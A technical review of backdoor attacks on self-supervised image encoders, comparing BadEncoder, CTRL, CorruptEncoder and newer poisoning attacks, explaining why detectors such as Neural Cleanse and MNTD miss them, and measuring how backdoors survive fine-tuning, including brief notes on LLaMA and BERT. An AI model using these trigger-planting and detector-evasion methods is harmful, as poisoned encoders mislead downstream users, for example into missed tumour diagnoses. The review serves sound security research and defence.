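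The SVHN results are weaker than they look. Some digits are more common than others, and the tests with trained classifiers targeted the most common one, so classifiers using a clean encoder already assigned 21% to 46% of the triggered images to it. In the zero-shot test, the clean classifier identified only 12% of the digits correctly, barely better than guessing, and assigned more than half of the triggered images to the target. A 100% success rate in that test is therefore weak evidence of the backdoor's effect.

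*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports the stricter flip rate alongside the ordinary success rate. On the balanced tasks, the choice between them hardly matters for BadEncoder. For example, trucks are the target class for STL10 and make up a tenth of its test images. With the CIFAR10 encoder, only 0.27% of the triggered images were not classified as trucks. Even if all of those were non-truck images, 99.7% of the non-truck images were still classified as trucks.

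The tests on public encoders also indicate that the attacker needs little data. Jia and colleagues used a random 1% of ImageNet as the shadow dataset for Google's encoder. For CLIP, whose training pairs they did not have, they used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10. The shadow images also need not resemble the encoder's original data. When they attacked the CIFAR10 encoder with 10,000 photographs of food, the success rate was 98% on STL10, 93% on GTSRB and 85% on SVHN.

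In the zero-shot case, there is no clean training that could disturb the backdoor. $L_2$ is especially important here because Jia and colleagues left the text encoder unchanged. The sentence vectors stay where they were, so the vectors of clean images must also stay in place, or accuracy on those images drops.

One encoder can also carry several backdoors. With three triggers for three classes of STL10, the success rates were between 99.7% and 100%. With one trigger each for GTSRB, SVHN and STL10, the success rates were 93%, 100% and 100%, and clean accuracy did not drop in this test either.

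Tao and colleagues later reran BadEncoder on nine combinations of encoder and task and measured success rates between 97.9% and 99.6%. They used the same triggers and reference images, so their results confirm that the method works as described but don't show how well it works with other reference images.

### Why three existing defences fell short

Jia and colleagues tried two methods for detecting backdoored classifiers, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, and one for resisting triggers, PatchGuard. All three came from research on ordinary classifiers.

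For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign images from other classes to it. A much smaller change for one class than for the rest suggests a backdoor, and the method flags a classifier if its anomaly score exceeds 2. The classifiers built on the tampered CIFAR10 encoder scored 1.94 for GTSRB, 1.34 for SVHN and 1.25 for STL10, so none was flagged, though the GTSRB classifier came close.

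Feng and colleagues got a different result for SVHN. Their classifier, also built on a backdoored CIFAR10 encoder with the digit one as the target, scored 2.18, which is high enough for Neural Cleanse to flag it. Neural Cleanse therefore sometimes detects this kind of attack, but not reliably. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) found a similar problem with ordinary backdoored classifiers. When the trigger was deliberately small and simple, Neural Cleanse almost always failed on the deeper networks.

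A more basic problem is that the method needs a classifier that includes the target class. Feng and colleagues built two more classifiers on the same encoder, for STL10 and GTSRB, neither of which has a class for the digit one. These classifiers scored 1.23 and 1.49. A user can therefore scan a classifier and find nothing even though the encoder is backdoored. In zero-shot use, there is no trained classifier to scan. Because of these limits, Feng and colleagues designed a detector that examines the encoder itself.

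MNTD trains a detector on clean and backdoored classifiers, 200 of each in this test. The detector was 50% accurate on ten clean and ten backdoored STL10 classifiers, no better than chance. Jia and colleagues suspect it failed because BadEncoder never interferes with the training of the downstream classifier. MNTD's backdoored training examples had acquired their backdoors during their own training, so they may not have resembled a classifier trained normally on a tampered encoder.

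The BadEncoder paper also adapted MNTD to examine encoders directly, and it reached 52%. The test covered only six encoders, and the paper acknowledges that more training examples might improve the result. The original MNTD paper used up to 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models for training.

PatchGuard limits the influence of any small area of the image on the prediction, rather than looking for backdoors. It then counts the test images for which it can prove that no patch up to a given size would change a correct answer. For the backdoored classifiers, that count was zero. Jia and colleagues suspect that the guarantee is too pessimistic, since it allows for a different worst-case patch on every image, while a backdoor uses the same one throughout. In practice, PatchGuard did reduce the attack success rate, to 56% on GTSRB, 60% on SVHN and 46% on STL10, but this is far from enough to protect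 a user.

### Which tasks inherit the backdoor

Jia and colleagues write that classifiers for different downstream tasks inherit the backdoor at the same time. This is true of the tasks they chose in advance, each with its own trigger and reference image. On the other tasks they measured only clean accuracy, to check that the tampering would go unnoticed. Feng and colleagues likewise report a 100% success rate for SVHN but no rate for STL10 or GTSRB, which don't have the attacker's target class.

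In a task the attacker did not foresee, the classifier should still give most triggered images the same label, as happened with NeuBA, but the attacker would not have chosen that label. None of these experiments measured whether this happens.

Jin and colleagues call an attacker "task-conditioned" if the attacker anticipates the type of task and the meaning of the target class well enough to collect matching images. They do not claim that their own attack transfers to unrelated tasks, and the same limit applies to BadEncoder. A common class such as a stop sign is easy to anticipate, and one encoder can cover several guesses at once, although Jia and colleagues tested no more than three.

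The attack may fail even if the attacker guesses the task correctly, because the user's classifier must also recognise the reference image. Jia and colleagues tested three photographs of trucks separately. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with the photograph the classifier recognised, but only 11.6% and 0.2% of the time with the two it misclassified.

The last figure is lower than a trigger with no effect would produce, since a tenth of the test images are trucks and most of them would normally be classified as trucks and counted as successes. Apparently the backdoor transferred with the wrong target, and the trigger moved even real trucks into whatever class the classifier had given the reference photograph.

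The attacker cannot check in advance whether the user's classifier will recognise the reference image, because that classifier doesn't exist yet. The main results describe the attack only when it does recognise the image. On a task with 76% accuracy, the classifier will often misclassify a single randomly chosen image. Using all three truck photographs together restored the success rate to 99.2%, so one recognisable photograph among several seems to be enough.

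Tao and colleagues tested how the choice of reference images affects DRUPE, using three images each time. The success rate was 99% with typical members of the target class, averaged 96% with random choices, and was 68% with deliberately atypical images.

A misread reference image may also explain a failed replication. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) used the published BadEncoder code in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, whose main finding is that retraining the whole encoder removes the backdoor. With the encoder frozen, they measured a success rate of 99.8% from CIFAR10 to STL10, but only 0.2% from STL10 to CIFAR10, where Jia and colleagues had reported 98.5% and Tao and colleagues later found 98.8%. Sha and colleagues conclude that BadEncoder is not stable across datasets and do not trace the cause. Their 0.2% is almost exactly the rate for the misread truck, but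 nobody has confirmed that the reference image is the cause.

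## What happens when the whole image encoder is fine-tuned

BadEncoder achieved its near-perfect results with frozen encoders. Many users instead fine-tune all the weights, usually because this raises accuracy. Sha and colleagues tested full fine-tuning and concluded that it removes the backdoor almost at once. Later experiments mostly support this conclusion for BadEncoder, but some backdoors in those experiments survived.

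### BadEncoder after one pass over clean data

Sha and colleagues planted BadEncoder's backdoor in ResNet-18 encoders they had trained with SimCLR. They adapted each encoder to a new task, once with the encoder frozen and once with full fine-tuning. They trained both versions for 200 passes over clean data at a learning rate of 0.0003, the same as in pre-training.

When an encoder trained on CIFAR10 was used to classify STL10 images, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with the encoder frozen and 12.7% of the time after a single pass of full fine-tuning, which took about 15 seconds on one GPU. A trigger with no effect would succeed about 10% of the time on STL10, so the targeted backdoor was mostly gone. Sha and colleagues report that full fine-tuning always removed the backdoor this quickly, and they say this remedy requires no extra work because users have reason to fine-tune the whole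 encoder anyway.

The test that transferred an STL10 encoder to CIFAR10 is not evidence for this, because the attack had already failed in that setting with the encoder frozen.

Sha and colleagues attribute the effect of fine-tuning to the learning rate. They argue that a high rate makes a network stop responding to the trigger, while a low rate preserves the network's accuracy. They tested this only on classifiers trained with labels and then fine-tuned on a clean version of the same dataset. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the backdoors still worked after 100 passes through the data. At 0.001 they faded gradually over that period, and at 0.1 they disappeared within one pass, but accuracy on clean inputs fell somewhat.

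This does not explain why a learning rate of 0.0003 was enough to remove the backdoor from an encoder in one pass. The training method may be part of the reason. The encoder experiments used Adam, which rescales every step, and the classifier experiments used a simpler method, so equal learning rates do not mean equal steps. The task probably matters too. An encoder has much more to learn from a new task than a classifier does from clean data it already fits, so the encoder's weights move further.

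In another experiment consistent with this, Sha and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers trained with labels on the 100 classes of CIFAR100 to recognize the ten classes of CIFAR10. The success rate of a simple patch trigger fell to 38% after one pass through the data and settled at around 20%. When classifiers kept their original task, some backdoors barely weakened in 100 passes.

### The layers that have to stay frozen

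The latent backdoor attack shows more exactly what fine-tuning has to change to remove a backdoor. Yao, Li and colleagues (*Regula Sub-rosa*, 2019) designed it for networks trained with labels. It ties the trigger to the target class at one chosen layer. If the user leaves every layer up to that one unchanged, a triggered image and a real image of the target class produce nearly the same vector there, so the later layers cannot distinguish them, just as a classifier on a frozen encoder cannot.

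In their main test of this limit, the attackers planted the backdoor at the 14th layer of a 16-layer face-recognition network. When the user retrained only the last two layers to recognise 65 new people, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. As soon as the retraining included any layer before the 14th, the rate dropped to 0%. (Jin and colleagues, who cite this result, give the fall as 99% to 0%.)

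The attacker cannot control which layers the user retrains, but can recommend freezing most of them in the instructions released with the model. Users have a reason to comply, because with a fixed set of training images, the face classifier became less accurate as Yao and colleagues retrained more of it. Moving the backdoor to a much earlier layer would protect it better, but their attempts largely failed. They think the early layers produce such large vectors that the optimisation is hard, and that an attacker with more data and computing power might succeed.

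### BadEncoder on more networks and tasks

In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested BadEncoder on three networks pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. They fine-tuned all the weights for 20 passes on each of six tasks, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for ResNet-18 and VGG-11 and 0.00001 for ViT. The table gives BadEncoder's attack success rate in per cent.

| Network | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Traffic signs | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 | Pets |
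|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 26.9 | 81.3 |
| VGG-11 | 9.6 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 59.0 | 33.6 | 75.1 |
| ViT | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

ResNet-18's rates on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 are about what a trigger with no effect would produce with ten and 100 classes. But on the pet dataset the backdoor still worked about 80% of the time, so full fine-tuning does not always remove even BadEncoder. All the high rates come from the Caltech and pet datasets, which are smaller than the other three. This may be partly because twenty passes over a smaller dataset involve fewer training steps. The number of steps cannot fully explain the difference, though, because on Caltech-101 the backdoor survived in VGG-11 but not in ResNet-18.

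ViT's attack success rate on CIFAR10 is far below the 10% that a harmless trigger would produce, so the backdoor cannot have disappeared. The encoder probably still responds to the trigger, but the response leads to a class other than the attacker's target, as with the misread truck photograph. ViT's very low learning rate would make this more likely. This counts as a failed attack by the usual measure, but the classifier would still be backdoored.

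NeuBA, the attack that ties triggers to fixed output vectors, gave different results in the same test. It succeeded 3% to 14% of the time in ResNet-18, 49% to 64% in VGG-11 and 56% to 82% in ViT. The low rates in ResNet-18 agree with what Zhang, Xiao and colleagues had seen in networks with batch normalisation. The success rate also depends on when it is measured. On Caltech-256, it fell from 97% after the second pass to 46% after the twelfth. NeuBA can be compared only roughly with BadEncoder, because some of the networks in the NeuBA tests were much less accurate even without a backdoor. On pets, for example, the clean ResNet-18 scored 60%, against 88% in the BadEncoder tests.

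Wang and colleagues also present their own attack, TransTroj, which succeeded at least 91% of the time in all 18 combinations of network and task. Its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, and the encoder's vectors for it resemble those for the target class. The user's own clean images of that class are then meant to help maintain the backdoor. Resetting the last convolutional layers of ResNet-18 before fine-tuning made little difference until four layers were reset. The success rate then fell from 99.7% to 33%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 88% to 79%.

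It is unclear how much of TransTroj's durability comes from the backdoor. Even a clean encoder places images with this trigger closer to the target class, so the trigger may work partly as an adversarial example. The main comparison omits the trigger's success rate on a clean encoder, which would separate the two effects.

Wang and colleagues argue that triggers that never occur in the user's data are easily forgotten, but in BERT such triggers were often the most durable.

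### One result by two measures

Jin and colleagues compared their own attack with four older ones under full fine-tuning. One of their tasks shows how the ordinary attack success rate can mislead. It uses Camelyon17, a collection of small microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, and the classifier has to decide whether each image shows a tumour. The attacker's target is "no tumour", so a successful attack could cause the classifier to miss a cancer. They fine-tuned on images from three hospitals and tested on images from another.

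With a ResNet-50, the latent backdoor attack had an attack success rate of 57.0% but a flip rate of only 1.9%. Clean accuracy was 83.3%. Suppose there are 1,000 test images and half show a tumour. The following illustrative split fits all three figures.

| Classifier's answer | 500 images without a tumour | 500 images with a tumour |
|---|---|---|
| "No tumour", with or without the trigger | 447 | 114 |
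| "No tumour" only with the trigger | 0 | 9 |
| "Tumour", with or without the trigger | 53 | 377 |

The attack success rate counts all the images in the first two rows, 570 of 1,000, or 57%. The flip rate counts only the tumour images whose answer the trigger changed, nine of 500, or 1.8%. The other 561 apparent successes would have happened without a trigger. Most were correct answers, and the rest were tumours the classifier misses anyway.

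Attack success rate is most misleading on tasks with two classes, where a trigger that has no effect still scores about 50%. On a task with 21 classes, the same attack had an attack success rate of 5.4% and a flip rate of 0.1%, so it clearly failed by both measures.

The flip rate also has a ceiling, because a tumour image that the classifier already gets wrong cannot be flipped. In the example, the classifier gets 386 of the 500 tumour images right, so even a perfect backdoor could flip only 77%. A flip rate of 70% can therefore mean a nearly perfect attack on a mediocre classifier or a weaker attack on a good one, and the clean accuracy helps distinguish the two.

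### What survived in ResNet, CLIP and DINOv2

Jin and colleagues' own attack still had a clear effect after full fine-tuning. They tested it on Camelyon17 and also on UC Merced, a collection of aerial photographs showing 21 kinds of land use, with "parking lot" as the target. The attacker had images from a different aerial collection that also includes parking lots. The table shows averages over five runs in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals for the flip rate. The last column gives the best flip rate that an older targeted attack reached in the same test.

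| Encoder and task | Attack success rate | Flip rate | Best older attack, flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Camelyon17 | 91.9 | 71.8 ± 12.3 | 63.3 |
| ResNet-50, UC Merced | 94.1 | 87.5 ± 1.6 | 17.9 |
| CLIP, UC Merced | 61.0 | 48.9 ± 17.3 | 0.6 |
| DINOv2, Camelyon17 | 71.5 | 40.5 ± 13.9 | 23.2 |
| DINOv2, UC Merced | 55.8 | 39.7 ± 9.2 | 5.3 |

The DINOv2 results matter most here because it is the only one of these encoders trained entirely without labels. The ResNet was trained on labelled photographs, and this version of CLIP was further trained with ImageNet labels. After fine-tuning, the trigger still caused the DINOv2 model to classify about two in five images from other classes as the target class, while clean accuracy was 99% on Camelyon17 and 91% on UC Merced. Full fine-tuning therefore does not always remove a targeted backdoor from a self-supervised image encoder.

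The attack is much less effective than on frozen encoders, and five runs are too few to measure its effect precisely. For DINOv2 on Camelyon17, the interval is about 27% to 54%. CLIP on Camelyon17 had an attack success rate of 73.3 ± 9.9%, but in a separate comparison over ten pairs of runs, the advantage over the best older attack was only borderline significant (p = 0.0625).

Some older attacks also survive fine-tuning. When the attacker and the user both drew their images from SVHN, the new attack succeeded 54% of the time in a ResNet-18, and two of the older attacks succeeded 54% and 52% of the time.

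The attacker still has to anticipate the type of task and the target class, and a further experiment suggests that even this may not be enough. The attacker prepared an encoder for SVHN, a dataset of photographed digits. After the user fine-tuned it on SVHN, the flip rate was 45.2 ± 3.9%. After fine-tuning on MNIST, which contains the same ten digits in handwriting, the flip rate was 0.04%, with a clean accuracy of 99.4%. The attack failed on MNIST apparently because the images looked too different from those in SVHN.

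The SVHN result somewhat favours the attacker, because the user's training images included the set that the attacker's images came from. In both cases the user trained for two passes at a learning rate of 0.0003. Sha and colleagues used the same learning rate and saw BadEncoder disappear within one pass, so an unusually low learning rate does not explain why this backdoor survived on SVHN.

In one test on SVHN, a large amount of clean data did not remove the backdoor. The user had about 600,000 training images, roughly 200 times as many as the attacker, and the attack success rate was still 55.3 ± 5.5%. A similar amount had been enough to disable Shen and colleagues' attack on BERT.

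Clean copies of the attacker's own images were far more effective. In another test, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time when the user's data contained none of the 919 images that the attacker had altered, and never when it contained clean, correctly labelled versions of all 919. With clean versions of a quarter of them, the average success rate was 47%, with an interval of almost 49 points on either side. Users can hardly plan to include these images, since they don't know which ones the attacker used. But the result suggests that the trigger is more than an adversarial pattern that fools any classifier, because it had no effect on the models trained with all 919 clean images.

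### Training only part of the encoder

Many users choose something between freezing the encoder and fine-tuning all of it, often to save memory. They may retrain only the last layers or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. There is little evidence on how backdoors in image encoders respond to such partial changes, and most of it comes from networks trained with labels.

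*Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023) tests a backdoor in object detection, which involves drawing a box around each object and naming it. The attack succeeds if the detector draws a false box for the attacker's class around the trigger. It succeeded 88.2% of the time with a frozen ResNet-50 that had learned from labels. When the researchers also trained the last one, two or three of the network's five stages, the success rate fell below 20% after six passes through the training data, and the detector improved on clean images. They suspect that the backdoor shares many neurons with ordinary recognition, so that improving one damages the other.

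The same paper shows that a backdoor can fail to transfer even when the encoder stays frozen. On Google's SimCLR encoder, BadEncoder succeeded 73.7% of the time in ImageNet classification but only 0.4% of the time in object detection. This is probably because a detector classifies separate regions of an image, whereas BadEncoder trains the encoder's response to the whole image. The paper's own attack, designed for both tasks, succeeded 98.4% of the time in classification and 37.6% of the time in detection.

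Jin and colleagues report a single run of low-rank adaptation, with a ResNet-18 and SVHN. The user trained 2.5% of the parameters, and the attack succeeded 55.0% of the time, about the same as after full fine-tuning.

The table arranges the results roughly by how much of the network the user changes.

| What the user trains | Network and attack | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier only | SimCLR ResNet-18, BadEncoder | 99.8 |
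| New detector only | SimCLR ResNet-50, BadEncoder | 0.4 |
| New detector only | Label-trained ResNet-50, Pre-trained Trojan | 88.2 |
| Low-rank corrections, 2.5% of parameters | Label-trained ResNet-18, Jin and colleagues' attack | 55.0 |
| Last two of 16 layers | Label-trained face network, latent backdoor | 100 |
| Detector and last one to three of five stages | Label-trained ResNet-50, Pre-trained Trojan | Below 20 |
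| Last layers, including any before the 14th of 16 | Label-trained face network, latent backdoor | 0 |
| Everything | SimCLR ResNet-18, BadEncoder | 12.7 |
| Everything | Label-trained ResNet-18, Jin and colleagues' attack | 54.1 |

Only rows with the same attack and the same task are directly comparable. In those rows, training more of the network weakened three of the four attacks, and the fourth is the one that survives full fine-tuning. The share of trained parameters does not reliably show how much the encoder changes. Low-rank corrections can slightly alter the output of many layers, while retraining only the last stage leaves the earlier layers exactly as the attacker released them.

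The comparison is clearer in language models. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), one backdoor in LLaMA worked 100% of the time after low-rank adaptation and after three methods that train only a few added prompt vectors, but 14% of the time after full fine-tuning. In RoBERTa, the backdoors were also weaker after a prompt method with more trainable parameters than after a similar method with fewer.

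If image encoders behave the same way, users who switch to an adaptation method that needs less compute may keep a backdoor that full fine-tuning would have removed. Jin and colleagues' run does not show whether this happens, because their backdoor survives both methods. A better test would apply low-rank adaptation to an encoder with BadEncoder's backdoor, which full fine-tuning usually disables.

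## Poisoned images in unlabelled training data

Unlike BadEncoder's attacker, someone who poisons unlabelled training data can only post altered images on the web and hope that a provider collects them, and cannot choose which images are compared during training. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) assume that this attacker knows nothing about the victim's network or training settings. They also point out that a provider would be unlikely to notice the altered images, since inspecting a large unlabelled collection takes about as much work as labelling it.

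### How matching two crops ties a trigger to a class

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label images containing a small coloured patch as Rottweilers. They paste the patch only on photographs of Rottweilers. Contrastive training takes two random crops from each photograph and adjusts the encoder until the crops have similar vectors. If both crops of a poisoned photograph contain some dog and the patch, the encoder can match them by either one. The patch is the easier cue because it looks nearly the same every time, so the encoder learns to detect it well. Because the patch appears only with Rottweilers, its vector ends up near theirs. A photograph of a bird with the patch then also gets a vector close to those of Rottweilers, and a classifier trained on clean images labels it a Rottweiler.

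Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, express this as a formula. They assume that the vector of a triggered image is a blend of the image's own vector and the trigger's:

$$f(x \text{ with } r) = (1-\alpha)\, f(x) + \alpha\, f(r)$$

Here $x$ is a clean image of the target class, $r$ is the trigger, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's weight in the blend. Real encoders satisfy this only approximately. If $x^+$ and $r^+$ are the same image and trigger as they appear in the other crop, the similarity that training tries to raise is

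$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\big].$$

The first term matches the dog with itself, as in ordinary training, and the middle term matches the trigger with itself. The bracket matches the trigger with the dog, which creates the backdoor. With a weak trigger, say $\alpha = 0.1$, the bracket's coefficient is 0.09 and the first term's is 0.81, so linking the trigger to the dog improves the training objective only a little. With $\alpha = 0.5$, all three coefficients are 0.25.

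Saha and colleagues tested whether the trigger has to be in both crops. They used MoCo v2, a contrastive method related to SimCLR, and pasted the trigger on only one of the two crops of each poisoned image. The number of triggered test images misclassified as the target class fell from 461 to 52, compared with 23 for a clean encoder.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, give an explanation that seems to contradict this result. They argue that a poisoned image works best when one crop shows only the object and the other shows only the trigger, and that Saha and colleagues' poisoned images are weak because both crops come from a picture of the target class.

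The two accounts are compatible if the outcome depends on what else the crops share. In the one-copy test, both crops still show the dog, so the encoder can match them by the dog and do better by ignoring a patch that appears in only one. When one crop shows only the dog and the other only the patch, the encoder can match them only by giving the dog and the patch similar vectors. Neither group tested this interpretation directly, but it explains why a trigger in one crop fails in the first case and works in the second.

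### Which training methods picked up the backdoor

Saha and colleagues compared six self-supervised methods. MoCo v2 pulls two copies of an image together and pushes other images away. BYOL only pulls the copies together, and MSF also pulls each copy towards the nearest neighbours of the other. Two older methods are Jigsaw, which trains the network to put the pieces of an image in order, and RotNet, which trains it to recognise how far an image is rotated. The masked autoencoder (MAE) predicts hidden patches of an image.

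They pre-trained the encoders on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, after poisoning half the images of one class (about 650 images, or 0.5% of the dataset). They then trained a linear classifier on each frozen encoder with clean labels for 1% of the images. MAE performed poorly with so few labels, so they fine-tuned the whole MAE encoder instead.

The table counts false positives, which are images of other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class when they carry the trigger. The validation set has 5,000 images, 50 of them in the target class, so the maximum is 4,950. Each count is an average over ten pairs of target class and trigger.

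| Method | Clean accuracy, poisoned encoder (%) | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder | Lowest and highest of the ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50.1 | 23 | 461 | 96 and 1,480 |
| BYOL | 61.6 | 15 | 1,442 | 289 and 3,682 |
| MSF | 60.1 | 13 | 830 | 14 and 2,520 |
| MAE, fully fine-tuned | 64.6 | 13 | 82 | 13 and 291 |
| Jigsaw | 20.2 | 47 | 58 | 5 and 88 |
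| RotNet | 20.3 | 49 | 63 | 13 and 154 |

The averages for BYOL, MSF and MoCo v2 correspond to 29%, 17% and 9% of the images from other classes. Most people would call an attack reliable only if it changed the predicted class of far more than 9% of users' images, but the trigger clearly had an effect, and clean accuracy did not fall. BYOL was the most affected even though it never pushes different images apart, so pulling copies of the same image together seems to be enough for the attack to work.

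Saha and colleagues attribute the low counts for Jigsaw and RotNet to these methods not training the encoder to represent two copies of an image similarly. That is plausible, but these encoders were also poor. With an accuracy of 20%, they barely recognised the target class, so a trigger had little to become associated with. The low count for MAE may come from the training method or from the full fine-tuning, which the other encoders did not undergo, and Saha and colleagues say they cannot tell which.

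In the last column, the number of false positives varies widely between pairs of target class and trigger. MSF had 2,520 when the target was ambulances but 14 when it was Rottweilers, which is about as many as a clean encoder had. Each pair had a different class and a different trigger, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

More clean labels did not help the user. When Saha and colleagues trained the classifier on 10% of the labels instead of 1%, the average rose from 461 to 606 for MoCo v2, from 1,442 to 1,872 for BYOL and from 830 to 1,491 for MSF. A better classifier presumably recognises the target class's features more reliably, including when the trigger produces them.

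They also tried MoCo v2 on the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes. Poisoning every Rottweiler image, 0.1% of the data, raised false positives from 52 to 1,013, or about 2% of the validation images. This figure understates the effect, because the trigger also caused many images to be misclassified as similar classes such as Dobermans. Still, the rate for the chosen class was much lower than on the smaller dataset, despite about twice as many poisoned images. Souly and colleagues' finding that a near-constant number of documents is enough to backdoor language models may therefore not carry over to images, although a test of one class and one trigger is too little evidence to be sure.

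### A trigger that survives the augmentations

Random cropping often removes a patch trigger. Li and colleagues designed their attack, CTRL, to avoid this problem. Its trigger is a repeating pattern, too faint for people to see, that covers the whole image, so almost any crop contains some of it. The attacker again adds the trigger only to images of the target class.

SimSiam, like BYOL, pulls copies of an image together without pushing other images away. CTRL had the following attack success rates, in per cent, with 1% of the training data poisoned and a classifier trained on top of the encoder.

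| Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3 | 61.9 | 74.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8 | 42.3 | 83.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | 20.4 | 37.9 | 39.2 |

In the same tests, Saha and colleagues' randomly placed patch succeeded 33% to 53% of the time on CIFAR-10 and at most 10% of the time on the two datasets with more classes. When Li and colleagues always put the patch in the lower right corner, it did no better than chance on any dataset. The two crops of a poisoned image seldom both include that corner, so they seldom share the trigger.

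Li and colleagues also claim a success rate of at least 99% on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is much stronger at test time than in the poisoned images. An attacker can strengthen the trigger in this way without affecting clean accuracy. Li and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 range from 85% with a ResNet-18 to 38% with a ShuffleNet, although they describe the attack as insensitive to the choice of network.

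CTRL's backdoor partly survived full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 86% of the time when only the classifier was trained and 72% when the whole model was fine-tuned. With a weaker trigger, the rates were 67% and 65%. BadEncoder's backdoor mostly disappeared after one pass over clean data, but in that test the user fine-tuned on a new dataset. CTRL's encoder had already learned from CIFAR-10, so fine-tuning probably changed it less.

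Li and colleagues also tested what happens when the user's task lacks the target class, which Jia and colleagues had not measured for BadEncoder. They pre-trained an encoder with SimCLR on poisoned CIFAR-100 images and used it to build a CIFAR-10 classifier, which was 56% accurate on clean images and 21% accurate on triggered ones. In such transfers, the backdoor acts as an untargeted one, though triggered images tended to go to classes that resemble the original target, such as "bus" when the target had been "truck".

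### The argument from invariance

Earlier researchers had found that self-supervised learning can make networks more robust to adversarial examples, probably because it trains an encoder to give differently altered copies of an image similar vectors, and so to ignore small changes. Li and colleagues suspect that this property, called representation invariance, also makes backdoors possible. If every copy of a poisoned image contains both the trigger and features of the target class, forcing the copies to have similar vectors mixes the two. The encoder would then treat the recurring trigger as part of the class.

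To support this, they derive a lower bound on the average similarity between a triggered image $\tilde{x}$ from another class and a clean image $x$ from the target class:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\tilde{x} \text{ with } r)^\top f(x)\big] \ge \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

The small number $\epsilon$ is at least 0 and below 1. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 0.04 for a trigger weight of 0.1, 0.55 for a weight of 0.8 and −0.05 for a weight of 0.95. A trigger that is too weak does not pull other images towards the target class, and one that is too strong hides the class features it should become attached to.

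A lower bound can fall without the similarity itself falling, so Li and colleagues also measured the effect. For each triggered image, they found the 100 clean images with the nearest vectors and counted how many belonged to the target class. As they made the trigger stronger, this share rose from 0 to 100% and then returned to 0. The attack success rate followed the same course with some delay. In a network trained with labels, the success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there.

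This is good evidence that the backdoor works by mixing the trigger with the class. It is weaker evidence for the claim about adversarial robustness, because Li and colleagues varied the trigger's strength but not the encoder's invariance. They present the robustness claim as speculation.

### Making better use of the crops

Zhang, Liu and colleagues based their CorruptEncoder attack on their idea that the object and the trigger should fall into different crops. It needed only three images of the target class, whereas previous attacks used hundreds. They poisoned 0.5% of ImageNet-100, pre-trained a ResNet-18 with MoCo v2 and built classifiers for four downstream tasks. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

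| Downstream task | Saha and colleagues' patch | CTRL | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 ImageNet classes | 5.5 | 28.8 | 96.2 |
| 100 other ImageNet classes | 14.3 | 20.5 | 89.9 |
| Pets | 4.6 | 35.4 | 72.1 |
| Flowers | 1.0 | 18.0 | 89.0 |

The last three rows show a targeted backdoor transferring to tasks whose classes differ from those in the pre-training data. As with BadEncoder, the attacker chose the task and target class in advance. The attacker also included images of that class in the poison.

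To test this mechanism, Zhang, Liu and colleagues changed the provider's cropping so that both crops came from nearby parts of the image, and both would contain the object or both would contain the trigger. The attack became less effective, as it should if their explanation is right, but the encoder also became worse.

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, asked why poisoning still lagged behind direct tampering. Let $u$ be the vector of a reference image, scaled to length 1, and $v$ the vector of a triggered image. Split $v$ into a part of size $a$ along $u$ and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it. Their cosine similarity is

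$$\cos(v, u) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}.$$

An attacker can therefore raise the similarity by increasing $a$ or by shrinking the remainder, which holds whatever else the encoder extracts from the picture. Suppose a triggered photograph of a panda has $a = 0.6$ and a remainder of size 0.8, which gives a similarity of 0.6. Halving the remainder raises the similarity to 0.83 without changing $a$. BadEncoder's loss does both, which fits Feng and colleagues' finding that the trigger made the vectors of unrelated photographs nearly identical. Earlier poisoning attacks linked the trigger to the target but did not train the encoder to shrink the remainder. The noisy alignment attack does so through the poisoned images alone.

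Chen, Gui and colleagues compared it with older attacks on ImageNet-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, using a linear classifier on the frozen encoder. Their CorruptEncoder figures are for an improved version. All figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues' patch | 50.9 | 70.2 | 51.2 | 33.9 |
| CTRL | 1.1 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
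| CorruptEncoder | 55.1 | 20.4 | 26.1 | 42.1 |
| Noisy alignment | 84.8 | 71.4 | 97.1 | 64.8 |
| BadEncoder (tampering) | 97.1 | 98.4 | 94.2 | 95.1 |

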